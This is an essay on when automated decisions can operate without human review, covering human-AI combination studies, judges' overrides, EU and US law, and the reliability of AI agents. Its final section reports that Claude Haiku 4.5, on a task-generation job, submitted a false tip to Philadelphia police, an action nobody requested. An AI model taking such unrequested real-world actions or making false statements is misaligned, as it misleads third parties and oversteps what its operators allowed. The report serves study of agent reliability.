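An institution can also ask a person about only part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues studied this in *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), using 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. A language model assessed all ten, and a formula combined its assessments with human judgements on a few aspects to predict the reviewers' average score.

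GPT-5-mini did very badly alone. When asked directly whether to accept papers, it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 that the conference had rejected. A formula based on the model's assessments of ten aspects of each paper missed the reviewers' average score by about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. Adding human judgements on three aspects reduced the error to about 0.48, the same as using human judgements on all ten.

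The choice of aspects to ask a person about mattered a great deal. A person's view is most valuable where it varies from paper to paper in ways the AI doesn't track, and where that variation affects the outcome. The best three aspects were the same for every paper: whether the evidence supported the claims, how original the work was, and how significant it was. Consulting a person wherever they and the AI were most likely to disagree did clearly worse. Some disagreements are consistent and can be corrected without asking anyone. For example, if the AI always scores clarity one point too high, a formula can subtract the point.

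Tan and colleagues didn't ask any reviewers to work this way. They used a language model to extract the human judgements from old reviews, and in most tests they predicted the scores attached to those same reviews, which probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. The scores are also opinions, so the study measures how well a few judgements stand in for a full review, not whether the conference would accept better papers.

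The researchers' rule never chose ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed it. A benefits office could have the same problem with a rare but serious matter, such as a claimant's mental illness. The researchers recommend deciding in advance which questions a person must always answer, and fully reviewing a random sample of cases.

### Whether the person adds accuracy

Passing hard cases to a person is worthwhile only if the person improves the decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. It expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations, so that results from different tasks could be compared.

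People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. In tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, they did worse by 0.27. When people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54.

One of the studies they cite used the same set-up for different tasks.

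| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right.

Newer AI has not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, but the pattern matches the earlier one, which came from almost entirely different studies.

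These averages are evidence against having a person approve every decision, which is what most experiments in the 2024 review tested. They are much weaker evidence about referral, where the person decides some cases and the software decides others. Only three experiments in that review divided the work in advance, too few to support a firm conclusion. In the 2026 data, dividing the work was associated with better results, but the studies differed in other ways that could explain this.

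### Officials who override scores

Experienced officials might do better than the volunteers in many experiments, since they know the work and have information the software lacks, but the evidence from courts is mostly discouraging. Angelova and colleagues estimate that bail judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with following the algorithm while releasing the same number of people. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The best tenth of judges made good use of information that the algorithm lacked.

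The same paper cites a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse hires.

A randomised trial gave judges a risk score in some cases but not in others. According to the review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) in *Man and Machine*, judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly with and without the score. With 1,891 cases, the trial could have missed a small effect, but a large improvement is unlikely.

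Results from child welfare are more encouraging. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes research on staff who screen calls about possible child abuse. In one study, the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In another, their judgement reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. Similarly, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on a real hiring platform produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's. In Kentucky, however, judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention.

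To find out whether its own staff resemble the child welfare screeners or the weaker judges, an institution has to compare their overrides with what later happened.

### Deference to automated advice

A reviewer can also fail by agreeing with the system too readily. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose applicants for interview from sets of five CVs. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, people chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time.

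The main applicants were about equally qualified, and participants had four minutes for each set, so following the AI was an easy way to choose. The experiment therefore shows how reviewers can adopt an AI's bias, but it doesn't show that they would accept an obviously worse applicant.

Better software may make reviewers less careful. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of job applicants whose real test scores were on record. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate spent less time on each application and judged less accurately than those whose AI was 75% accurate. The difference in accuracy was clear on a scale that included the recruiters' confidence, but weaker in a simple count of right and wrong decisions. Both groups still did better than recruiters with no AI.

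Other experts barely react to scores. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues with 19,545 applications to a selective US university, two models of similar accuracy gave different scores to over 70% of the applicants. The researchers chose at random which score the admissions officers saw, and a higher score made almost no difference to an applicant's chance of admission. The officers protected applicants from the effects of an arbitrary choice of model, but scores with so little influence can't have improved many decisions either.

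The officers had essays and references to consider, and the university had told them to treat the score as a rough guide. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also find little sign that judges defer too much, and in Virginia risk scores influenced sentencing less over time. Deference seems most likely where reviewers have little time and no other information, as in many jobs that consist of approving a computer's output.

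Incentives can also discourage people from overriding a system. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases with and without algorithmic recommendations. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges expect less blame for a mistake if the algorithm recommended the decision. An employee who must justify overrides but not approvals has a similar reason to agree with the system.

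### Comparing the software with review as it works in practice

An unaided system should have to match the reviewed system as it really operates, including the bad overrides made by hurried staff. Institutions often defend human review by imagining a reviewer who catches the software's mistakes and leaves its correct decisions alone, while vendors often defend removing review by showing that their software beats people working without it. Neither comparison shows what the institution would gain or lose by removing review.

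The invented system makes 99 mistakes in 1,000 cases. If staff review every decision and correct a third of the mistakes, the final number of mistakes depends on how many correct decisions they overturn.

| Arrangement | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Software decides everything | 99 |
| Staff review everything and overturn 2% of correct decisions | 84 |
| Staff review everything and overturn 4% of correct decisions | 102 |
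| Software decides 700 cases, and staff decide the other 300 and get 20% wrong | 79 |

A change of two percentage points in the rate of bad overrides determines whether reviewing every case helps or does harm. Few institutions could tell which their own reviews do, because they record how often staff override the software but not how often the overrides are right. Referral does best here, but only because the software would have got 80 of the 300 hard cases wrong and the staff get fewer wrong.

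An institution can measure this before letting any decision take effect without review. It records the software's decision and lets staff handle the case as usual. Independent assessors who haven't seen either decision then establish the right answer for a sample of cases. This gives one error rate for the software alone and another for the software with review.

If the software does as well alone as it does with human review, accuracy is a weak reason for review, though the law may still require meaningful human involvement. Matching a poor system that has human review, such as Michigan's, is still not enough to justify unaided decisions.

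The comparison also goes out of date. If recruiters pay less attention as their software improves, those who caught a third of its mistakes last year may catch a much smaller share after an upgrade. The institution therefore has to measure both error rates again whenever the software changes.

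## Why passing an accuracy test may not be enough

Suppose the benefits office's software is right about 99% of the people it accuses, and the office has tested it on enough claimants to show this. Some lawyers and computer scientists would still object to letting it stop benefits unaided. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, call this a question of legitimacy, meaning whether an institution is morally justified in using such a system at all. They separate legitimacy from fairness between groups, because a company can equalise its error rates across groups and still have no good claim to make the decision.

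### Reasons and appeals

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that decision-making software should be compared with bureaucracies rather than with individual human minds. They are answering a common defence of such software, that human minds are black boxes too. Bureaucracies make most decisions about loans, benefits and university places, and they have written rules, records and appeals precisely because individual officials are inconsistent and hard to read. An institution that replaces its officials with software can lose those protections.

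A good accuracy test addresses two possible faults in decisions. They can be inconsistent, or they can be consistent but have no sensible basis, like those of a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes. A stable score that predicts the right outcome avoids both faults, but it can still go wrong when someone's circumstances don't fit the form. In one automated assessment for home care, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee. Anyone reading the whole file would have seen that this was absurd, but the software had no field for the amputation.

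To appeal a decision effectively, people need to know the reasons for it. A Michigan claimant who was told only "you committed fraud" couldn't correct a mistake caused by averaged wages, but could have produced a payslip if told "you worked in the first week of May." Appeals can also expose faults that testing missed. British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over about 20 years on the evidence of faulty software.

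The argument is weaker in hiring. US employers may generally reject people for any reason the law doesn't specifically prohibit, as Bambauer and Zarsky note, and few explain themselves to every rejected applicant. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that anyone making high-stakes decisions still owes the people affected some justification out of respect, even if they can apply elsewhere. That is a reason to tell applicants what the software measures and to show that it predicts performance. It is a weaker reason to give all 800 rejected applicants a hearing, especially since each successful appeal would take one of the 200 posts from somebody else.

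### Judging someone by what others did

Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, objected to a court's use of his COMPAS score at sentencing. According to *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2024), he objected partly because the score came from statistics about other people's reoffending and not from data about him. The state's Supreme Court rejected the challenge in 2016, holding that the score gave the judge "more complete information".

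Loomis's complaint is too broad if it rules out all generalising from other people. An insurer charges the owner of a red sports car more because other owners of such cars have had accidents, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan accept that every prediction from past cases works this way. A judge's hunch about a defendant also comes from earlier defendants. Bambauer and Zarsky add that human decision-makers can't avoid proxies either. The legal alcohol limit for drivers is a widely accepted proxy for impairment, even though it fits some people better than others.

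A narrower version of the complaint is much stronger when the decision is an accusation. If 95 of the 100 tenants in a building have cheated on their benefits, an office that accused all 100 would be right 95% of the time, which would satisfy most standards discussed so far. But its only evidence against an honest tenant would be what her neighbours did. That evidence would be the same whether or not she had cheated, and she could have done nothing to prevent it. A record of undeclared wages is different, because it normally exists only if she worked. Legal philosophers have debated such cases for decades, and many think no one should be convicted on statistics alone, however high the percentage. An office that accepts this has to check what kind of evidence supports a flag, as well as how often flags are right.

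The objection has less force against an employer or an insurer, since each has to guess about the future and neither is blaming anyone.

Solove and Matsumi also worry that data records what people did but not why. This was a problem in Michigan, where fraud required intent and MiDAS had no way to establish it. They also argue that decisions about people call for emotion and moral judgement, which software lacks. That is a good reason for caution where a decision depends on mercy or blame. Their emphasis on quantifiable data fits older scoring tools better than current language models, which can read a claimant's letter of explanation. Whether a model weighs the explanation well would be hard to settle with an accuracy test, because people disagree about the right answer.

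### Predicting an outcome and improving it

An institution needs more than an accurate prediction to decide what to do. Suppose a court can afford to send reminders to 100 defendants and has to choose between two groups of that size.

| Group | Would miss court without a reminder | Would miss court with one | Missed hearings prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Medium risk | 30 | 15 | 15 |

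In this invented example, the high-risk defendants mostly miss court on purpose, while many in the medium-risk group simply forget. If the court used a perfectly accurate risk score to decide who gets reminders, it would send them to the group where they do less good. To learn where reminders work, the court would have to send them to some defendants at random and compare the results. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan make the same point about policing, where accurate crime forecasts may lead officers to see more crimes and make more arrests without preventing any crime.

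The institution may also be predicting the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a healthcare algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients, partly because they received less care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. It could still have passed a test of how accurately it predicted costs. Bambauer and Zarsky treat this as a design flaw that a better prediction target might fix. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan raise the possibility that the health system really did want to cut costs, in which case the prediction suited its goal but the goal was objectionable.

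*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2023) develops these concerns into a general case against "predictive optimization", its term for using machine learning to predict people's futures and then making decisions about them based on those predictions. It sets out seven objections and tests them against eight real applications. Several concern accuracy: social outcomes are hard to predict, the people assessed may differ from those in the training data, and performance may vary between groups. A developer could answer these with good enough evidence. Other objections would remain, including that accurate predictions may not lead to better outcomes and that it is difficult to offer a real appeal without losing the savings that made automation attractive. The paper concludes that developers should have to justify using such a system at all, instead of leaving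 critics to prove it harmful.

Shifting the burden makes sense for bail and child welfare, where the institution could act to change the outcome it predicts. The case is weaker for hiring, because an employer that picks people who will do the job better does get better work, so predicting well is nearly the same as improving the outcome. The definition also leaves out most fraud detection, which infers what someone has already done.

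### The harm in refusing a better system

Bambauer and Zarsky object to setting accuracy against fairness, because inaccuracy is itself unfair: it treats similar people differently for no good reason. Rejecting a more accurate system therefore harms people too. In the New York bail study, using the algorithm could have cut the number of people jailed by an estimated 41.9% with no more missed hearings. If that estimate is even roughly right, a court that leaves bail decisions to judges out of respect for human judgement is also keeping many people in jail needlessly. Those people don't complain because they never learn that a different method would have released them.

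Solove and Matsumi use the name "Awful Human Argument" for the claim that software should make decisions because people often make them badly. They accept that people do, but argue that software changes which facts count, rather than just making the same decisions better. That is a reason to check what a system leaves out, but the harm done by officials who make more mistakes still matters.

Bambauer and Zarsky treat accuracy as only one aim among others. They suggest asking first whether to rank people at all, and give the example of US health insurers, which the law bars from basing their terms on existing illnesses even though those illnesses predict costs very well. They also set aside whether people have a right to a human decision. Their argument shows that such a right has drawbacks, but leaves open whether it is worth having despite them.

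In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The board brings together the EU's data protection regulators. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber deactivated accounts temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently for persistently low ratings. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were deactivated. Uber has stopped the practice and has appealed against the fine.

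In an invented example of suspected fraud, software blocks 100 drivers' accounts a week, and 80 of those drivers cheated. Staff choosing 100 accounts without the software would be right about 70 of them. Under a third arrangement, drivers flagged by the software have two days to reply before any block, and a member of staff reads the replies. Ten of the 20 honest drivers clear themselves, and four of the 80 cheats persuade the staff member not to block them.

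| Arrangement | Honest drivers blocked | Cheats blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 20 | 80 |
| Staff alone | 30 | 70 |
| Software, with a chance to reply first | 10 | 76 |

If staff replaced the software, ten more honest drivers would lose their income every week, as Bambauer and Zarsky would predict. Letting drivers reply helps more honest drivers than either alternative. It clears ten of them and frees four cheats, so it is worth doing unless freeing a cheat is more than 2.5 times as bad as blocking an honest driver. This ignores the two extra days that cheats can work. Bambauer and Zarsky warn that human appeals can reduce accuracy, which could happen here. If staff believed almost every story and freed 40 cheats, letting drivers reply would be worthwhile only if blocking an honest driver were at least four times as bad as freeing a cheat.

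A company can usually keep accurate software and add a fair procedure, then measure how the procedure affects errors. The other objections matter less for ratings. A driver's ratings come from that driver's own customers, so the objection to judging people by others' conduct mostly doesn't apply. But a company that permanently deactivates a driver because it predicts poor service hasn't tried to improve that service, and a warning or some training might have kept the driver in work.

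Even in the last row, ten honest drivers lose their income. The company can truthfully tell them that any other arrangement would have wronged more people. That justifies the system, but it doesn't restore their lost income, so they still have a good claim to a further appeal and compensation.

### "An appropriate level of accuracy"

European law regulates accuracy and unaided decisions separately. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include those used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

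Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the European Commission uses "accuracy" to mean a system's ability to do the job it was designed for, taking into account the risks to health, safety and rights. The term doesn't mean the share of decisions the system gets right. The company that develops the system must list and justify its accuracy measures, and report expected accuracy both overall and for relevant groups of people. In most cases, the company assesses its own compliance.

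The Act sets no accuracy figure for any use. It leaves the developer to make all four choices that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify: which measures to use, how to balance them, which data to test on, and what result is acceptable.

European standards bodies are drafting a technical standard, prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness. Using it will be voluntary, but a company that follows an officially adopted standard is legally presumed to comply. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard to cover how developers select, measure and document accuracy, and to let them decide which error rates are acceptable. That is reasonable, because no single number could suit both a CV filter and a cancer detector. But a developer could pick a flattering measure, document it carefully and pass. A regulator could reduce that risk without setting a universal number, by requiring developers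 to state the relative weight they gave each type of error and report the expected wrong decisions per 1,000 people.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses certain high-risk systems to make decisions that significantly affect them, so it doesn't rely on accuracy alone.

### When EU law forbids unaided decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An institution that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

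Accuracy is not one of the exceptions, so a system that was right 99.9% of the time would still have to qualify for one, as MiDAS would have. The Dutch authority could therefore find against Uber without first establishing how often its blocks were wrong.

Companies could once easily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having one company calculate a score and another make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice largely ended this practice in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

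Under the ruling, making a score more accurate also makes Article 22 more likely to apply to the company that produces it, because lenders have more reason to follow the score. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor of CV-scoring software if low scores nearly always end an application. Privacy Track adds that a tool can determine the result without rejecting anyone, for example by hiding low-ranked candidates from the recruiter's default view.

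In February 2025 the court also strengthened the right to reasons. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

In November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decisions in recruitment for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action. National regulators that choose to join will examine the Article 22 right and candidates' right of access to their data. The action could reveal how often recruiters disagree with their software.

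The UK, by contrast, has loosened its general restriction on automated decisions. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed institutions to make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided they tell the people affected, let them make their case, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A UK employer can therefore let software reject applicants, but many of the employers the Information Commissioner's Office spoke to thought their tools only supported decisions. An employer that doesn't realise it is making automated decisions is unlikely to offer the safeguards.

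### The four-fifths rule

US law has no general equivalent of Article 22. In hiring, the main requirement for evidence comes from discrimination law, through the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that four federal agencies adopted them in 1978. An employer whose selection method has an "adverse impact" on a group must carry out a formal validation study, according to an article on Mondaq, or remove the impact.

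The usual test for adverse impact is the four-fifths rule. If a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest rate of any group, the rule treats this as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose the employer with 200 posts has the following results.

| | Applicants | Hired | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 132 | 22% |
| Women | 400 | 68 | 17% |

Dividing 17% by 22% gives 77%, so the employer fails. If two of the men it hired had been women, the ratio would have been 81% and it would have passed. The gap is also slightly too small to rule out chance by the usual test. Cases like this are why the Guidelines treat four-fifths as a rule of thumb and allow for statistical significance and small numbers.

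The result depends on how selective the employer is as well as on the software. If scores follow a bell curve, these hiring rates mean that men's and women's average scores differ by only about 0.18 standard deviations. An employer that used the same software to hire half of its applicants would hire about 53% of the men and 46% of the women, a ratio of 86%, and would have no duty to validate it.

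Validation under the Guidelines is also a low bar for letting software decide unaided. The Guidelines generally require a statistically significant correlation with job performance, but set no minimum size for it. In a study of 200 hires, a correlation of .14 is enough to be significant. If that were the software's true correlation, the employer would make about 116 good hires, compared with 100 by lottery. The Guidelines protect people against unequal harm from bad tests, and only indirectly against bad tests themselves. Software that ranked applicants at random would usually select similar shares of each group, so it might never need a study.

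Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* describes three stages in a court case about adverse impact. First, the applicant must show that a practice has an unequal effect. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less adverse impact.

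### The Guidelines' standing in late 2026

On June 9, 2026, the Department of Justice issued an opinion that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. It argued that their validation requirements far exceed those of the Civil Rights Act, and that common selection methods should be presumed lawful. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed the Guidelines from its rules for federal hiring but kept the requirement that selection methods be job-related.

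The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against private employers, plans to rescind its own version. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the agency had not published one when the National Law Review described the plan.

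Rescission would not repeal the statute. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) notes that employers remain liable for unjustified unequal effects under the Civil Rights Act and under state and local laws. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former agency leaders also dispute the Justice Department's reasoning, which they argue conflicts with years of Supreme Court decisions and relies heavily on an opinion that only one justice signed.

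The dispute matters for AI because the two sides would require very different things of a vendor. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that any screening device should have to measure what the job requires. The former officials say that under the Justice Department's approach, a practice would be vulnerable only if it had "no plausible job-relatedness". A program that matched keywords in CVs could probably meet that standard without anyone checking whether its scores predict performance.

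### State laws

Few US states forbid AI from making decisions about people unaided, and the clearest bans concern health insurance. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified health professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer's software can't make that decision alone, however accurate it is, but it may still approve care.

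States have been less strict about hiring. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and has required them to tell people when they use it, but it doesn't require a human to make the decision. From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require businesses to tell people when software replaces human judgement in significant decisions, and in many cases to let them opt out or appeal to a person. An employer won't have to offer the opt-out if it uses the software only to assess applicants' ability to do the job and the software doesn't unlawfully discriminate. To qualify, the software must also work for that purpose, but the regulations don't specify how well it has to work.

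## Whether the same bars work for AI agents

The systems discussed so far mostly judge cases that somebody gives them. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, which it chooses itself. Suppose the employer with 200 posts gives an agent a database of CVs, an email account and a video interview tool, and tells it to fill the posts. The agent searches for candidates, writes to them, interviews those who reply and rejects the ones it rates unsuitable. To find out whether the agent is good enough to do this unaided, the employer might run a validity study, which psychologists developed for tests and interviews.

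### What a validity study takes for granted

Such a study assumes one defined decision, a fixed instrument, a known criterion and a stable population. A recruiting agent strains all four assumptions.

A hiring test informs one decision, whether to hire. A recruiting agent makes many smaller decisions about each person, such as whether to contact them and how long to wait for a reply, and early mistakes limit everything that follows. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* points out that even a perfect ranking can't include a qualified candidate the search never found. If the database contains 500 suitable people and the agent finds 300, the employer could study the agent's interviews thoroughly and never learn about the other 200.

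Candidates who take a paper test all get the same questions, but an AI agent may ask each candidate something different and might treat the same candidate differently on another day.

Job performance is a sensible criterion for hiring, but not for the earlier steps. If the employer judged the agent's emails by how many people reply, misleading emails might score higher than honest ones.

An agent that searches for candidates partly chooses the population it assesses. If it searches differently, the base rate among the people it interviews changes.

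The employer can still make one comparison, which treats the whole process as a single selection method. It can assign its vacancies at random to the agent or to its staff, then compare the share of hires from each who do the job well. This share, the success ratio, means the same thing however many steps the process has. But the comparison takes months, doesn't show which step went wrong, and leaves out anyone the agent harmed along the way.

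### How errors add up

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, each with a 99% chance of going right, and any error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 go right is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. To raise that chance to 95%, each step needs a success rate of 0.95^(1/50), or about 99.9%.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
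| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

A 99% accuracy bar would be demanding for a single hiring decision but could be much too low for each step of an agent's work.

This calculation doesn't fit real agents well, partly because they repair some of their errors. If the agent in the example repaired four errors in five, its chance of finishing without a lasting error would rise from 61% to 90%. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, found that most of them eventually recovered when the simulation rejected a command, though some did so very inefficiently. One model had 468 rejections for choosing invalid sites before seven of its commands succeeded. The agents did worse when nothing signalled a mistake, and tended to lose track of details or leave out final steps.

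Recruitment gives few such signals. An email to a wrong address bounces, but no error message appears when a search misses a suitable candidate or when the agent forgets that someone asked for extra time because of a disability.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes another kind of error, in which a small early mistake can stay in an agent's working notes and distort everything built on it, so the result is internally consistent but wrong. For example, a recruiting agent might misread a preferred qualification as a requirement and then reject every applicant who lacks it.

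*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimated that agents kept repeating their own mistakes in about 20% of failed runs on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These figures are only a rough guide, because classifying the failures took some judgement and agents have improved since.

Whether errors spread also affects how much a test proves. Suppose one agent wrongly screens out 1% of suitable applicants at random. Another misreads the job description in 1% of runs, and in those runs it screens out every suitable applicant. Both have the same average error rate. A trial run with 500 suitable applicants would almost certainly reveal the first agent's errors, but it would have a 99% chance of missing the second's, because all 500 decisions depend on one reading of the job description and so test it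 only once.

The employer can avoid much of this difficulty by counting whole runs. By the rule of three, if 60 separate runs produce no serious error, the employer can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of runs go seriously wrong. This holds no matter how the errors within a run are related, provided the test runs resemble the real ones.

### Succeeding every time

Researchers measure an agent's consistency by giving it the same task several times. Their usual measure, pass^k, is the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds in all *k* attempts. A more lenient measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 90% chance of success would succeed five times in a row 59% of the time (0.9^5), but *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that real results often depart from this formula.

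The next table compares two invented agents. Agent A always succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 10. Agent B has a 90% chance of success on every task, regardless of its earlier results.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| All five attempts succeed (pass^5) | 90% | 59% |
| At least one of five succeeds (pass@5) | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| Most of the five succeed | 90% | 99% |

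With agent A, the employer could find the ten impossible tasks and give them to a person. With agent B, it could run each task five times and take the majority answer, as long as the agent only gives answers. This doesn't work if the agent also acts, for example by emailing applicants, because five runs would send an applicant five emails.

A single run can't show which of these agents a real agent resembles, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes papers for too often reporting only one run.

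*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer service tasks, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds.

No model was very consistent. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the general ones, despite large gains in accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of attempting a task. Many models also gave different results when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. However, the newest models broke fewer rules and judged their chances of success more accurately.

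The consistency score for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and one that succeeds four times scores 0.36. But an agent that fails all five times also scores 1, so any bar for consistency needs to be paired with a bar for success rate.

Newer models have similar trouble with some kinds of work. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5, analytical tasks in tiers labelled "go", "divert" and "stop". The best agent made every decision correctly in all three attempts on only 11% of the "divert" tasks, and 11 of the 13 agents did so on none. The agents' failures recurred from one attempt to the next, so taking a majority vote would have helped little. On the "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved each task either every time or not at all.

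A bar based on pass^k also needs a value for *k*. Setting *k* to the number of people the agent will assess would be too strict. An agent that is right about 99.9% of applicants has only a 37% chance of assessing 1,000 without a mistake, yet one mistake in 1,000 is far fewer than a recruiter would make. A small *k*, such as five, is more useful for checking how much an outcome depends on luck. The employer can then decide how many mistakes to tolerate based on the harm they do, as it would for any other system.

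*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes setting the minimum results before testing starts, running more tests where mistakes would do more harm, and keeping the measures separate instead of combining them into one score. Separate minimums make it harder for good results on harmless tasks to hide a rare disaster.

### Actions nobody asked for

On the night of July 18, 2026, an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had given Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, the job of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page was about the murder and had a tip form. According to 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's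 *Anthropic* (2026), citing the company's account, reports that the page contained no description of a perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

The police site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October. Anthropic had found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it.

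Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups unintended model actions into four categories, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic says the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". It thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, but says this view may change.

This error fits none of the four cells of right and wrong decisions, because each cell compares a decision with the right answer, and nobody had asked the model to decide anything about the murder. An ordinary success rate might even have counted the run as a success, because the model found a page, came up with a task and completed it.

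Anthropic told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions works only for dangers somebody has foreseen. The safety score used by Rabanser and colleagues has the same limitation, because it counts violations of constraints the tester defines beforehand. It works for familiar dangers such as wrong charges and refunds, the most common violation in their airline tests, but it could easily have missed the tip.

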